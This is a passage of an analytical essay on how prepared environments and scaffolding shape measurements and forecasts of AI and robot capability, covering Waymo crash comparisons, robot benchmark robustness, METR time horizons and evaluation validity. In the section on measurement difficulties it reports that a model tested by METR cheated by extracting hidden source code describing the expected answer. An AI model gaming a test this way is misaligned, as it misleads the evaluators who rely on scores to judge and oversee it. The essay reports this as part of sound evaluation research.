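Without the correction, the overall benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%, so even a large error in the correction would leave most of the difference. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes the human record look somewhat better than it is.

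The matching is incomplete. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for this because the mileage records do not give the time of day. None of the cities gets much snow. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it represents present traffic, not a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo says there is no suitable public data on taxi drivers, who might be the most natural comparison.

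Comparing cities helps show how much the streets contribute to Waymo's low injury crash rate. On the streets where Waymo drives, human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's rate is only about 20% higher in San Francisco. If Waymo's low rate came mainly from easy streets, it should differ much more between the two cities. Los Angeles fits less well, because Waymo's rate is highest there although the human rate is fairly low. Injury reporting may also vary between cities.

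Results from new cities need more caution. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but it drove so few miles there that human drivers would have had only about two. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

Waymo's overall safety advantage over human drivers has stayed about the same as the service has grown. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers at about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) gave the same figure at 220 million. Since the totals are cumulative, the advantage must have been about as large over the miles added between the two reports as it was before.

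Waymo's researchers have published the method in a scientific journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports crashes to the federal road-safety regulator and publishes a list of the reports, so outsiders can check the counts. The comparison is therefore much stronger than an ordinary company claim, although Waymo still chose the method and runs the cars.

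### The freeway restrictions

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that several of the cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

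The crash comparison doesn't help us judge this, because it leaves out freeways. Even if it included them, cars that drove into a closed road without hitting anything would not have changed the figures. A crash rate measures harm well, but it can miss a failure to understand a situation when luck or other people's caution prevents an accident.

Construction is also hard for a car that relies on a map, since the usual lanes may be closed for one night. The cars' sensors should detect cones and parked patrol cars, so an outdated map is unlikely to be the whole explanation. After years on public roads, Waymo's cars could still misread a situation that most drivers would recognise at once.

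### Moving the objects in a robot's test

Researchers can change a robot's surroundings much more freely than a taxi company can change a city. A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated household-style tasks, after training them on 50 human demonstrations of each task.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted by barely visible amounts. A model could therefore score close to 100% by memorising 40 sets of movements. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested this possibility by changing one type of condition at a time, in 10,030 variations. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CogACT2*, ran a newer model on the same variations. Each model had trained only on the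 standard demonstrations of these tasks:

| What changed | π0 (2025 test) | OpenVLA-OFT (2025 test) | CogACT2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 97.1% | 99.4% |
| Camera position | 13.8% | 56.4% | 91.1% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.0% | 31.9% | 93.0% |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8% | 79.5% | 95.5% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 88.7% | 99.6% |
| Background | 81.4% | 93.3% | 99.4% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 75.8% | 95.9% |
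| Object layout | 68.9% | 74.2% | 90.2% |
| All variations | 53.6% | 69.6% | 94.6% |

π0 and OpenVLA-OFT scored within three points of each other on the standard test. When the arm started in a different pose, both scored far lower, and the gap between them grew to 26 points.

OpenVLA-OFT scored fairly well on reworded instructions largely because it was ignoring the words. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction, it did almost as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell nearly to zero, and it tended to reach for the original object.

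Zhou and colleagues found similar behaviour in other models. In one task, the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper where the bottle had been. It moved in nearly the same way when they replaced the instruction with random letters. The robot could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but it failed when told to do both in one instruction.

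More varied training data reduced some of these weaknesses much more than others. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with changed conditions. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera positions, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses.

CogACT2 was not trained on the changed versions of these tasks, so its 94.6% is better evidence that the model itself has become more flexible. It was trained on about 9,800 hours of other robot demonstrations and on movement targets that a program derived from still photographs. But the test had been public for a year, and developers can keep design choices that happen to score well on it.

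Scores for other recent models vary widely. *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026) reports 89.6% in July 2026, while *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another model fell from 96.75% on the standard tasks to 80.03% on the variations. The model in *Leap-VLA* (2026), from November, reached only 69.2%, about the same as OpenVLA-OFT a year earlier, and it scored 53.5% under changed lighting. Small differences between studies may come from how they ran the test. *ELMO* (2026) found that some LIBERO-Plus instructions contained stray text from file names, such as camera settings, and removed it.

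LIBERO-PRO moves objects further and sometimes changes the goal, and progress on it has been much slower. With objects in new positions, CogACT2 succeeded 32.7% of the time, and an older model, π0.5, succeeded 28.2% of the time. CogACT2 scored 98.9% when only the wording changed, but 33.5% when the task itself changed. A forecaster who saw only the LIBERO-Plus scores might think the problem of moved objects was nearly solved.

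Some of the remaining failures understate what robots can do. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a way to steer a robot model without retraining it. For π0.5, steering raised the success rate from 26.6% to 37.4% when objects had swapped positions and from 26.0% to 45.9% when the task had changed, so the model must have been capable of more than its ordinary scores suggested. But success fell from 86.5% to 71.9% when the objects looked different and from 96.4% to 79.9% when the instructions were reworded, so the average hardly changed. In METR's scheme for sorting failures, this is a tradeoff.

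### General-purpose robots outside the simulator

Tests on physical robots are slow, so they tend to be small. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, say that typical studies run fewer than 15 trials per task under only a few conditions. A robot with a true success rate of 82% would still succeed in all 15 trials about one time in 20. Liao and colleagues ran 2,331 trials while varying the camera, the table height and the position of the object. They also developed a way to choose the most informative trials, which typically saved 20% to 40% of the work. *X2Real* (2026) adds that the number of robots and test sites limits what researchers can do, which is why so much evidence comes from simulation.

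Liang and colleagues tested CogACT2 on a two-armed robot after training it on 64 hours of demonstrations with that robot. It picked up the right object and put it in the right place 93.3% of the time with familiar objects in new arrangements, and 60.0% of the time with unfamiliar objects and tablecloths. On a task that also required passing the object from one hand to the other, the same change reduced success from 90.0% to 46.7%. The results for unfamiliar objects appear to be 9 and 7 successes out of 15, so they could easily be 20 points too high or too low, but the drop is large enough that it is probably real.

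On a second robot, the same model emptied a washing machine in every trial and moved factory parts from a tray to a conveyor belt in 86.7% of trials. The parts lay at random angles, which Unimate could not have handled. But the robot had first trained on 18 hours of demonstrations of this job. Some of the preparation once done with clamps and conveyors was now done through training data, which someone watching the robot would not see.

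Humanoid robots have also begun to do factory work. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. The trial was long but narrow, since the robots handled the same few kinds of part and put them in a fixed place. It tested only one of the jobs a person could do there, though the robots' human shape suggests they could do them all.

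Homes are much less uniform. *WorldEdge* (2026) tested five learned control systems in simulated houses and found that none fully completed any of the tasks it attempted. Success required the robot to let go of the object and everything to stay in place for two seconds. The researchers then used a looser measure, which counted any attempt that moved the right object by at least three centimetres. This is reasonable for ranking systems that all scored zero on the stricter measure, but it does not show that a robot can finish a task such as putting away a cup.

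Remote operation can make a home robot seem far more capable than its model is. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home. When NEO cannot do a chore alone, a worker wearing a virtual-reality headset controls it remotely. This is much more help than Waymo's remote assistance provides, because the worker supplies the movements as well as the decisions.

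When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal visited, a human operator controlled what she saw NEO do, and it took about five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher. Because a person was making the decisions, the slowness must have come from the robot's body or from the difficulty of controlling it remotely. Remote operation can therefore help separate the causes of failure. If a skilled operator cannot do a chore through the robot, a better model alone may not help much, but if the operator does it easily, the model needs to improve. Later versions of NEO may well be faster and do more by themselves.

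### Did preparation hide a lack of ability or help to build it?

Factories are the best evidence that preparation hid a lack of ability. Industrial robots spread around the world for half a century while staying almost useless outside their work cells. Someone who saw only the welding and glass-fitting might have expected household robots by the 1980s. The models that grasped at missing bottles in 2025 could have misled people in the same way, because they scored above 90% only when nobody moved the bottle.

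Driverless cars best support the view that prepared surroundings were an early stage, after which operators steadily widened the conditions. The cars drove first on an empty desert track, then in a mock town and then in five large urban areas, and along the way operators removed the person from the driver's seat. San Francisco's streets did not become three times easier to drive on in those years, so Floridi's 2011 explanation, which credited the surroundings, is hard to defend for Waymo's cars today, even though detailed maps are themselves a form of enveloping.

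Preparing the surroundings also helped machines become more capable. Waymo could gather experience on real streets because it began with ones its cars could handle. A robot working in a factory can likewise record examples for training its successor. Unimate's successors worked in factories for decades, but for most of that time they replayed fixed programs and learned nothing from the work. Prepared surroundings seem to lead to wider ability when the machine can learn from what happens there and the operator has a reason to use it in less prepared places. A carmaker whose parts always arrive in the right place has little reason to pay for a robot that can find them.

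The range of surroundings in which robots and driverless cars can work has not widened steadily. Cruise closed, Waymo stopped driving on freeways twice in a year, and robot models got much better at handling new camera positions but only slightly better at handling objects in new places.

The work needed to prepare each new city would help decide between the two readings for driverless cars. If mapping, testing and staffing the tenth city takes as much work per mile of road as the first did, Waymo has mainly become faster at building envelopes. If the work per mile keeps shrinking, the cars need less support. Waymo has been opening cities more quickly, which fits the second possibility, but a company with more money and staff could do that without changing the cars. The public crash data do not include preparation hours.

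The crash data also cover only the miles Waymo chose to drive. Suppose a fleet would have 0.5 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary conditions and 10 in the worst 5% of conditions. If it drives in all conditions, its rate is 0.975. If it stays parked in the worst 5%, its rate is 0.5, nearly half as high, with the same cars and software. The human average still includes crashes in those conditions. In cities with mild weather, this effect is probably too small to explain an 82% difference, but it could be much larger in a city with long, icy winters.

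For the same reason, the 82% does not show how Waymo's cars would do in an unmapped town, in snow or without remote staff. It also does not show how much of the safety comes from the model, the sensors, the map or the remote staff, and there may be no single answer because the contribution of each may depend on the others. Companies must report crashes, but they can mostly decide what to publish about remote help and cancelled trips. The evidence on humanoid robots is weaker still, because the companies that sell them usually choose the task, count the successes and decide whether to mention any human operator.

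## How environmental support affects capability forecasts

Suppose a forecaster extends the time-horizon trend to estimate when AI agents will be able to do jobs that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours. Environmental support can matter in three ways. It may raise the benchmark horizon above what the same agents would manage in an office, so the forecast starts too high. It may also account for some of the growth in the horizon, if scaffolds have been improving along with the models. Finally, an agent that can do the job may still be no use to an employer if the workplace doesn't provide the support it needs.

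### From a gap in ability to a delay in months

Suppose that agents' horizon on real work is *k* times shorter than on a benchmark, and that both horizons double every *D* months. The real-work horizon has to double log₂ *k* times to reach the level that the benchmark horizon has today, so it runs behind by

$$\text{delay} = D \log_2 k$$

If *k* is 8 and *D* is 4 months, that is three doublings, or 12 months. A gap of 16 instead of 8 would add only four months.

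The table applies this to the 160-hour job. The numbers are illustrative, with a horizon of 16 hours on tidy tasks and 2 hours on messy ones:

| Tasks | Horizon now | Doubling time | Time to reach 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 16 hours | 4 months | 13 months |
| Messy, same pace | 2 hours | 4 months | 25 months |
| Messy, slower pace | 2 hours | 6 months | 38 months |
| Messy, faster pace | 2 hours | 3 months | 19 months |

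When the two paces differ, the delay depends on the target. With the slower pace, it is about 25 months for a target of 160 hours and 31 months for 1,600 hours, and it keeps growing for longer targets. In this example, getting *k* wrong by a factor of two puts the forecast off by four months, but expecting the time horizon on messy tasks to double every four months when it takes six puts the forecast off by more than a year.

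Environmental support can also contribute to the measured doubling time. A time horizon that doubles every four months doubles three times a year. If one of those doublings came from better scaffolds and two from better models, the models alone would double the horizon only every six months. A forecast based on the combined trend would then be too fast once developers ran out of improvements to the scaffolds, though they might not run out. The doubling time could also shrink if AI speeds up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted METR study which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

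The step from ability to use depends partly on how much failure an employer can tolerate. METR gives a general formula for the task length at which an agent succeeds with probability *p*:

$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With *β* = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so it reaches a given task length two doublings later, or eight months if *D* is 4. The 99% horizon is 1/99 of the 50% horizon and reaches that length about 27 months later. A programmer with good tests can discard failures and may accept 50% reliability, but someone whose agent sends payments to suppliers may need 99% or more. The calculation for 99% is also optimistic, since METR notes that agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them, and an agent that fails 2% of even the shortest tasks has no 99% horizon.

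### The latest trend and why it is harder to measure

The seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025 now looks too long for recent models. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's revised estimates in early 2026 put the doubling time at about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about three months for 2025 alone. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding) as quickly.

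No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, when METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the latest doubling time at 3.6 months and reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

That figure relies on new tasks that are much longer than the old ones, and timing people on them is expensive, so most of the human times in the new set are estimates. This was already a problem in January, when METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks. In March, METR found that about 80% of its estimates fell within a factor of four of the true time, which is a wide margin for estimates used as the unit of measurement.

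The fitted curve can also produce odd estimates near the top of the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. When METR's analyst changed the model's results so that it never failed a task of under 15 minutes, the estimate fell to nine hours, even though the change improved the results. Without failures on those short tasks, the curve could drop more steeply, and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Excluding METR's public tasks lowered the same model's horizon to just over seven hours.

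*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's benchmark horizon. If horizons double every four months, the two ends of that interval are about 15 months apart. The uncertainty about this one model's horizon is therefore larger than the 12-month delay in the first example.

METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would shift a forecast by about five months, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the trend's slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether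 METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would change the slope.

Cheating also makes capability harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR caught and scored such runs, so a flaw in the task environment strongly affected the result. The same month, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

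The November update also included some tasks that require judgement. Models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff considered none of them good enough to use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Claude Opus 5.5 did reach "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from a year earlier, when every model was clearly below it. But there are too few of these tasks to fit a trend, so forecasters have the best data on the kind of work that gives agents the most support.

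### Is the gap with real work constant or growing?

The evidence for a constant gap comes mostly from comparisons between benchmarks. Success rates rose by 40 percentage points on both the messier and the tidier halves of Kwa and colleagues' tasks, and METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though at very different levels.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some reason to expect a growing gap between work that a program can check and work that it can't. Progress sped up on three of the measures it examined, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and so provide rewards for reinforcement learning. It did not find a speedup on a test in which models work without outside tools, but that test had too little early data to rule one out. If progress has sped up only on checkable work, the recent doubling time is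 the wrong one for forecasting office work.

In METR's maintainer study, acceptance by maintainers rose more slowly than test scores, which seems to support the same conclusion. This evidence is weak because it comes from a few older models and compares percentages. The gap in percentage points can grow even when maintainers accept the same share of passing patches. If they always accept half, a rise in the pass rate from 20% to 60% raises acceptance from 10% to 30%, and the gap grows from 10 points to 30.

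Better evidence would come from following agents in actual jobs, and AI companies have begun to publish some. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks from OpenAI's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. They completed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models, so *k* varies between tasks even within one company.

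Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons from OpenAI and Google data with those extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the real horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while the extrapolated horizons for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam concludes that the charts badly mislead people about AI's current level and future growth.

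The ratios are less dramatic when converted into time. With a doubling time of four months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of 20 months and a 41-fold gap is a delay of 21 months. The gap also seems smaller at a lower success rate. A rough curve through OpenAI's two figures, 80% success at 16 minutes and 46% at about three hours, crosses 50% at a little over two hours. A 40-hour week is about 18 times longer than that, which is a delay of 17 months. This comparison mixes numbers from different sources, so it is only a guide to the size of the effect.

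Naam's claim about growth matters more. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than it would have on METR's trend, and if that continued, the delay would lengthen every year. But the comparison covers only four months, and its benchmark figures are reconstructed from Epoch's index of other benchmarks, not measured by METR. OpenAI's staff may also have begun to hand over harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hold the measured horizon down, whereas METR's set of tasks is fixed.

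An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, such as those where the agent lacks permission to open a file it needs. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Under the simple curve with *β* = 1, this cuts the 80% horizon from a quarter to a sixteenth of the 50% horizon on the possible tasks. If 20% are impossible, no improvement in the model could produce an 80% horizon of any length. The gap with a benchmark without impossible tasks would keep growing as models improved, although granting the right permissions would close much of it in a day.

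*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The horizons of 16 and nine minutes fall in the range where difficulty barely changes. If real work has a similar range, which nobody has shown, agents could pass through it quickly and the delay would be a few months shorter than the formula gives.

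There is good evidence that a large gap exists, but the evidence that it is growing is suggestive but thin. A forecaster could reasonably assume the same doubling time for both kinds of work as a central case, and treat a longer one for real work as a serious alternative.

### Forecasts that were too bold and too cautious

In 1965, Herbert Simon forecast that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. The most impressive programs at the time proved theorems in logic and played board games, which are tasks with fixed rules, complete information and a clear result. By 1985, factory robots were still mostly repeating stored movements. Simon had been too optimistic even about board games. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, but it took 39 years for one to beat the champion in a match. Slow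 progress on such well-defined tasks was part of the error in his 1965 forecast, but most of it came from assuming that these tasks were representative of all work.

Forecasts about driving have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something that would be very hard to reduce to rules for a computer. Six years later, Google revealed that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads under human supervision. Levy and Murnane had assumed that programmers would need to write the rules themselves, but learning from examples made that unnecessary. In 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year, which did not happen. He was promising something close to a car that could drive anywhere,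 whereas Waymo expanded city by city on streets it had chosen and mapped.

In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne tried to estimate automation across a whole economy. Working with other machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether computers could do 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, using nine features of each job from an American government database. The features represented three "engineering bottlenecks" they expected to limit automation: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. One feature, how often the job involves cramped or awkward spaces, described the surroundings.

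Frey and Osborne put 47% of American employment at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. This was an estimate of what would become technically possible, though people often quote it as a forecast of job losses. High employment since then therefore does not refute it. Their ranking of occupations is easier to check. They gave the job of dishwasher a 77% chance of being automatable and that of mathematician about 5%. In November 2026 Claude, guided by a mathematician, proved the Riemann hypothesis. A year earlier, a home robot had taken about five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher, even with a person controlling it.

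The ranking has held up badly, though neither estimate is simply wrong, since both jobs still exist and proving theorems is only part of what mathematicians do. The job data probably contributed to the poor ranking. The database rates how much dexterity a job requires compared with other human jobs. Washing dishes rates low because nearly everyone has enough dexterity to do it, but a robot may not. Frey and Osborne did recognise that employers can make a job easier to automate by simplifying it, and gave the example of prefabrication, which moves building work from a varied site to a controlled factory.

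Some recent forecasts were too cautious. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that an AI able to solve the games would still need more actions than people do, because it would have to explore more. GPT-6 Astra, in the harness that kept its reasoning, used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people. Both the forecast and the result compared AI with members of the public who had no special skill at puzzles.

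Forecasts of the time horizon have missed in both directions within six months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls thinking that an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was plausible, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of that year, with an 80% chance that it would be no more than about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours within weeks, and by November the figure was about a working week. The November figure comes from a different set of tasks, so it is an imperfect test of her forecast, but she had already called the forecast much too conservative in March.

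These last errors are small in terms of time. Greenblatt's fast scenario was about eight months ahead of events at 2025's doubling rate, and Cotra's median was perhaps three months behind. Simon was wrong by decades. Greenblatt and Cotra were predicting scores on much the same test that had produced the trend, while Simon, Musk and in part Frey and Osborne were predicting what machines would do in surroundings where nobody had tested them. Someone who uses the time horizon to predict the automation of office work is making both kinds of forecast, and should expect most of the error to come from the second.

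### Discounts, fixed delays and abler models

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, would discount benchmark results heavily. They argue that benchmarks favour what is easy to measure, and that organisations take a long time to adopt a technology even when it works. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor welcomed METR's new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended ones. The best support for this position is probably the data from OpenAI and Google, along with Epoch's failure to get any model to produce work that meets the standard expected of an employee.

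However, a discount alone delays a forecast only a little. If the horizon doubles every four months, dividing it by 40 adds less than two years. Expecting change over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, also requires believing that the gap will keep growing, that the trend will slow, or that adoption will be slow whatever the models can do. They do argue for slow adoption, and their forecast has to depend mostly on that argument.

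Forecasters who expect a fixed delay take the same gap and assume that real work follows the benchmark trend some months later. This view is supported by the similar trends across fields and by the stability of the doubling time when analysts change their methods. It also gives a clear prediction. If real work is 20 months behind, agents in mid-2028 should have about the same horizon on real work as they had on METR's tasks in late 2026. The view is weakest for work that requires judgement. None of the tasks behind the trend is as messy as writing a research paper, and if designing a useful experiment depends on something that training on checkable tasks does not improve, there is no reason to expect it to follow the same curve after any delay.

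Others expect the gap to shrink because more capable models need less support. The delay at 160 hours would then fall from 12 months to under six, as the faster-pace row in the table above shows. Some evidence supports this view. Astra scored far higher than the older GPT-5.6 Sol even in the harness that discarded its reasoning, newer robot models cope much better when someone moves the camera, and Waymo's cars have kept their safety record as the service has expanded to more cities. But in these cases developers worked hard on a known weakness. The experiments on GAIA did not show that stronger models were reliably less sensitive to their scaffolds, and robots still do badly when objects are in new places. Mythos 5 solved tasks that no earlier public model had, yet METR saw it occasionally misread detailed instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

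Each of these positions is probably right about some work. Models will probably need less help with tasks that their developers can train them on with feedback. The fixed delay fits fairly well for jobs that resemble METR's software tasks but involve unfamiliar code. A heavy discount makes the most sense for work where success depends on a particular client's taste or on facts that nobody has written down.

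### Rebuilding workplaces and software to suit agents

So far the workplace has stayed the same while the models improve, but companies can also change the workplace, as carmakers did for their robots. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) argues that this is the more practical route for AI agents. Websites and business software suit people, who hardly notice if search results change from one day to the next or a page takes ten seconds to load. But each such variation is another chance for an agent to fail during a long series of steps.

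Their example is an agent that buys supplies for a company. It finds suppliers, compares prices, asks about custom orders, negotiates, pays and checks the delivery. If the environment gives a correct response at each of *n* steps with probability *δ*, independently of the others, the chance of getting through them all at the first attempt is

$$P = \delta^{n}$$

With six steps, the agent succeeds 26% of the time when *δ* = 0.8, 53% when *δ* = 0.9, and 94% when *δ* = 0.99. Ding and Wang want environments that return consistent answers, rank results by relevance alone, let the agent check each item against an independent record, and respond within a stated time.

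The formula leaves out retries. If the agent can detect a bad response and retry each step once, with the same 90% chance of success, it completes each step 99% of the time and the whole series 94% of the time. A more persistent agent in the old environment therefore does exactly as well as the original agent in the rebuilt one. Ding and Wang fairly reply that retries use up time and a limited query budget. Some steps, such as a payment, are also unsafe to repeat. Still, they argue that rebuilding the environment works better than making agents sturdier, but they don't measure this. They also work for Alibaba, which runs large online marketplaces, and they conclude that commercial supply platforms are especially valuable environments for AI.

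Some rebuilding has begun. Ding and Wang cite the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools and data; a Google protocol that lets agents interact with one another; and payment software for agents from companies such as Stripe. These examples show that suppliers expect demand, but they are little evidence of how many ordinary firms have reorganised their work around such tools.

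Rebuilding a job can speed up adoption without any gain in the agent's ability, because agents can have longer horizons on tidy tasks than on messy ones. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 16 hours on tidy tasks and two hours on messy ones, and a messy job takes a person eight hours. Under the simple curve, the agent would succeed at the job 20% of the time. If the employer writes down the unstated requirements, adds automatic checks and puts the files in order, the success rate rises to 67%. If horizons double every four months, the employer would otherwise have waited a year for the same result.

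The largest effect may come from letting agents work without looking at a screen. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require this. If a company connects an agent directly to its accounting system, so that it reads figures as text instead of finding them on a screen, the change is equivalent to 21 to 27 months of progress under the formula. That is probably an overestimate, because the screen tasks also differed from the others in other ways. But it would explain how an agent could go from useless to routinely used in one office while another office with the same model saw no change.

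There is no reason to expect firms' progress in rebuilding their work around AI agents to double every four months. American factories could buy electric motors in the 1890s, but the economic historian Paul David found that the large productivity gains came only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned whole plants around the motors. Software is quicker to change than a factory, but a firm has to agree on its procedures before it can write them down for an agent, and the people who know them may have little reason to help.

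OpenAI's own results suggest a limit to how much environmental support can help. Few workplaces can be better suited to AI agents than a company that builds them, with its skilled staff, digital work and strong incentives to adapt, yet OpenAI's agents still had an 80% horizon of minutes. Frontier research is unusually hard, so agents in an insurance office might do better after less preparation. But a better-organised workplace would not remove the failures in judgement that METR found, because a firm cannot store the ability to tell which experiment is worth running in a database, as it can a price list.

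A forecaster who watches only adoption could mistake this process for rising ability. If ten thousand firms rebuilt their invoicing for agents next year, use would rise sharply, and the forecaster might extrapolate that agents would soon run the rest of the office. If firms that have changed nothing leave a capable model unused, the forecaster could make the opposite mistake and conclude that the model cannot do the work. In both cases it would help to know how much preparation each new firm needed, the same figure that is missing for Waymo's new cities.

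## Making evaluations show what they measure

Forecasters can seldom find out how much preparation a city or an office needed, but people who design tests can choose the supports, vary them and record what they did. Whether a test result supports a forecast depends on two kinds of validity. *Construct validity* is whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *External validity* is whether a result holds outside the test conditions.

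Take the claim "this model can do software engineering", and suppose the evidence is that an agent passed 80% of SWE-bench Verified. To get from that score to a decision to use the model, an employer has to accept at least six inferences:

1. The patches that passed the tests are good ones. METR's maintainers would have rejected many such patches.
2. The agent would do about as well on new problems of the same kind. It might not if it remembers the benchmark's code from training.
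3. The score reflects the model and not just the harness it ran in.
4. Fixing these problems is a fair sample of software engineering. Engineers also find out what users need, design new systems and decide what not to build.
5. The agent would do about as well on the employer's own code, with vaguer requests and files it may not have permission to open.
6. The work would be worth the cost of the tokens and of the people who check it.

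The doubts about graders, harnesses and the range of tasks concern construct validity, while those about new problems and the employer's code concern external validity. The last inference is about value, and it can be wrong even when the model is very capable.

Evidence for one inference does little to support the others. Using a stricter grader, for example, does not show how well a model handles vague requests. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) treats validity as an argument built from several kinds of evidence rather than a checklist. The way people access a model can also matter. Testers often use an API, a connection meant for programs, but *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that the resulting scores do not reliably hold for chatbot interfaces. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which examines construct validity in language-model benchmarks,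 includes a simple check for each benchmark: "would a person really use a model in this way?"

### Sampling situations as well as people

The psychologist Egon Brunswik thought his colleagues were inconsistent. They chose the people they tested carefully so that they could generalise to other people, but they chose tasks for convenience and still generalised to other situations. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, add that psychologists rarely sample people at random either, and often use students.

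Brunswik's alternative was *representative design*, in which the experimenter defines the population of situations the results should apply to, then draws a random sample from it. In 1944 he used it to study how well people judge size. Over four weeks, an experimenter followed a student through her daily life, stopped her at random moments, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured the object. The study covered 180 situations.

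A typical laboratory experiment on size would show people objects at one fixed distance. Larger objects then always make larger images on the retina, so nobody can tell whether people are judging the size of the object or of the image. Experimenters can vary size and distance separately, but they may then create combinations that never occur in life. Brunswik worried that an experiment might be "a bearded lady at the fringes of reality". Humanity's First Exam uses specially selected questions that are unusual by design.

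People now often describe realistic tests as having "ecological validity", but *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* points out that Brunswik used the term to mean how closely a cue correlates with what it indicates. This is close to cue validity in the take-the-best heuristic.

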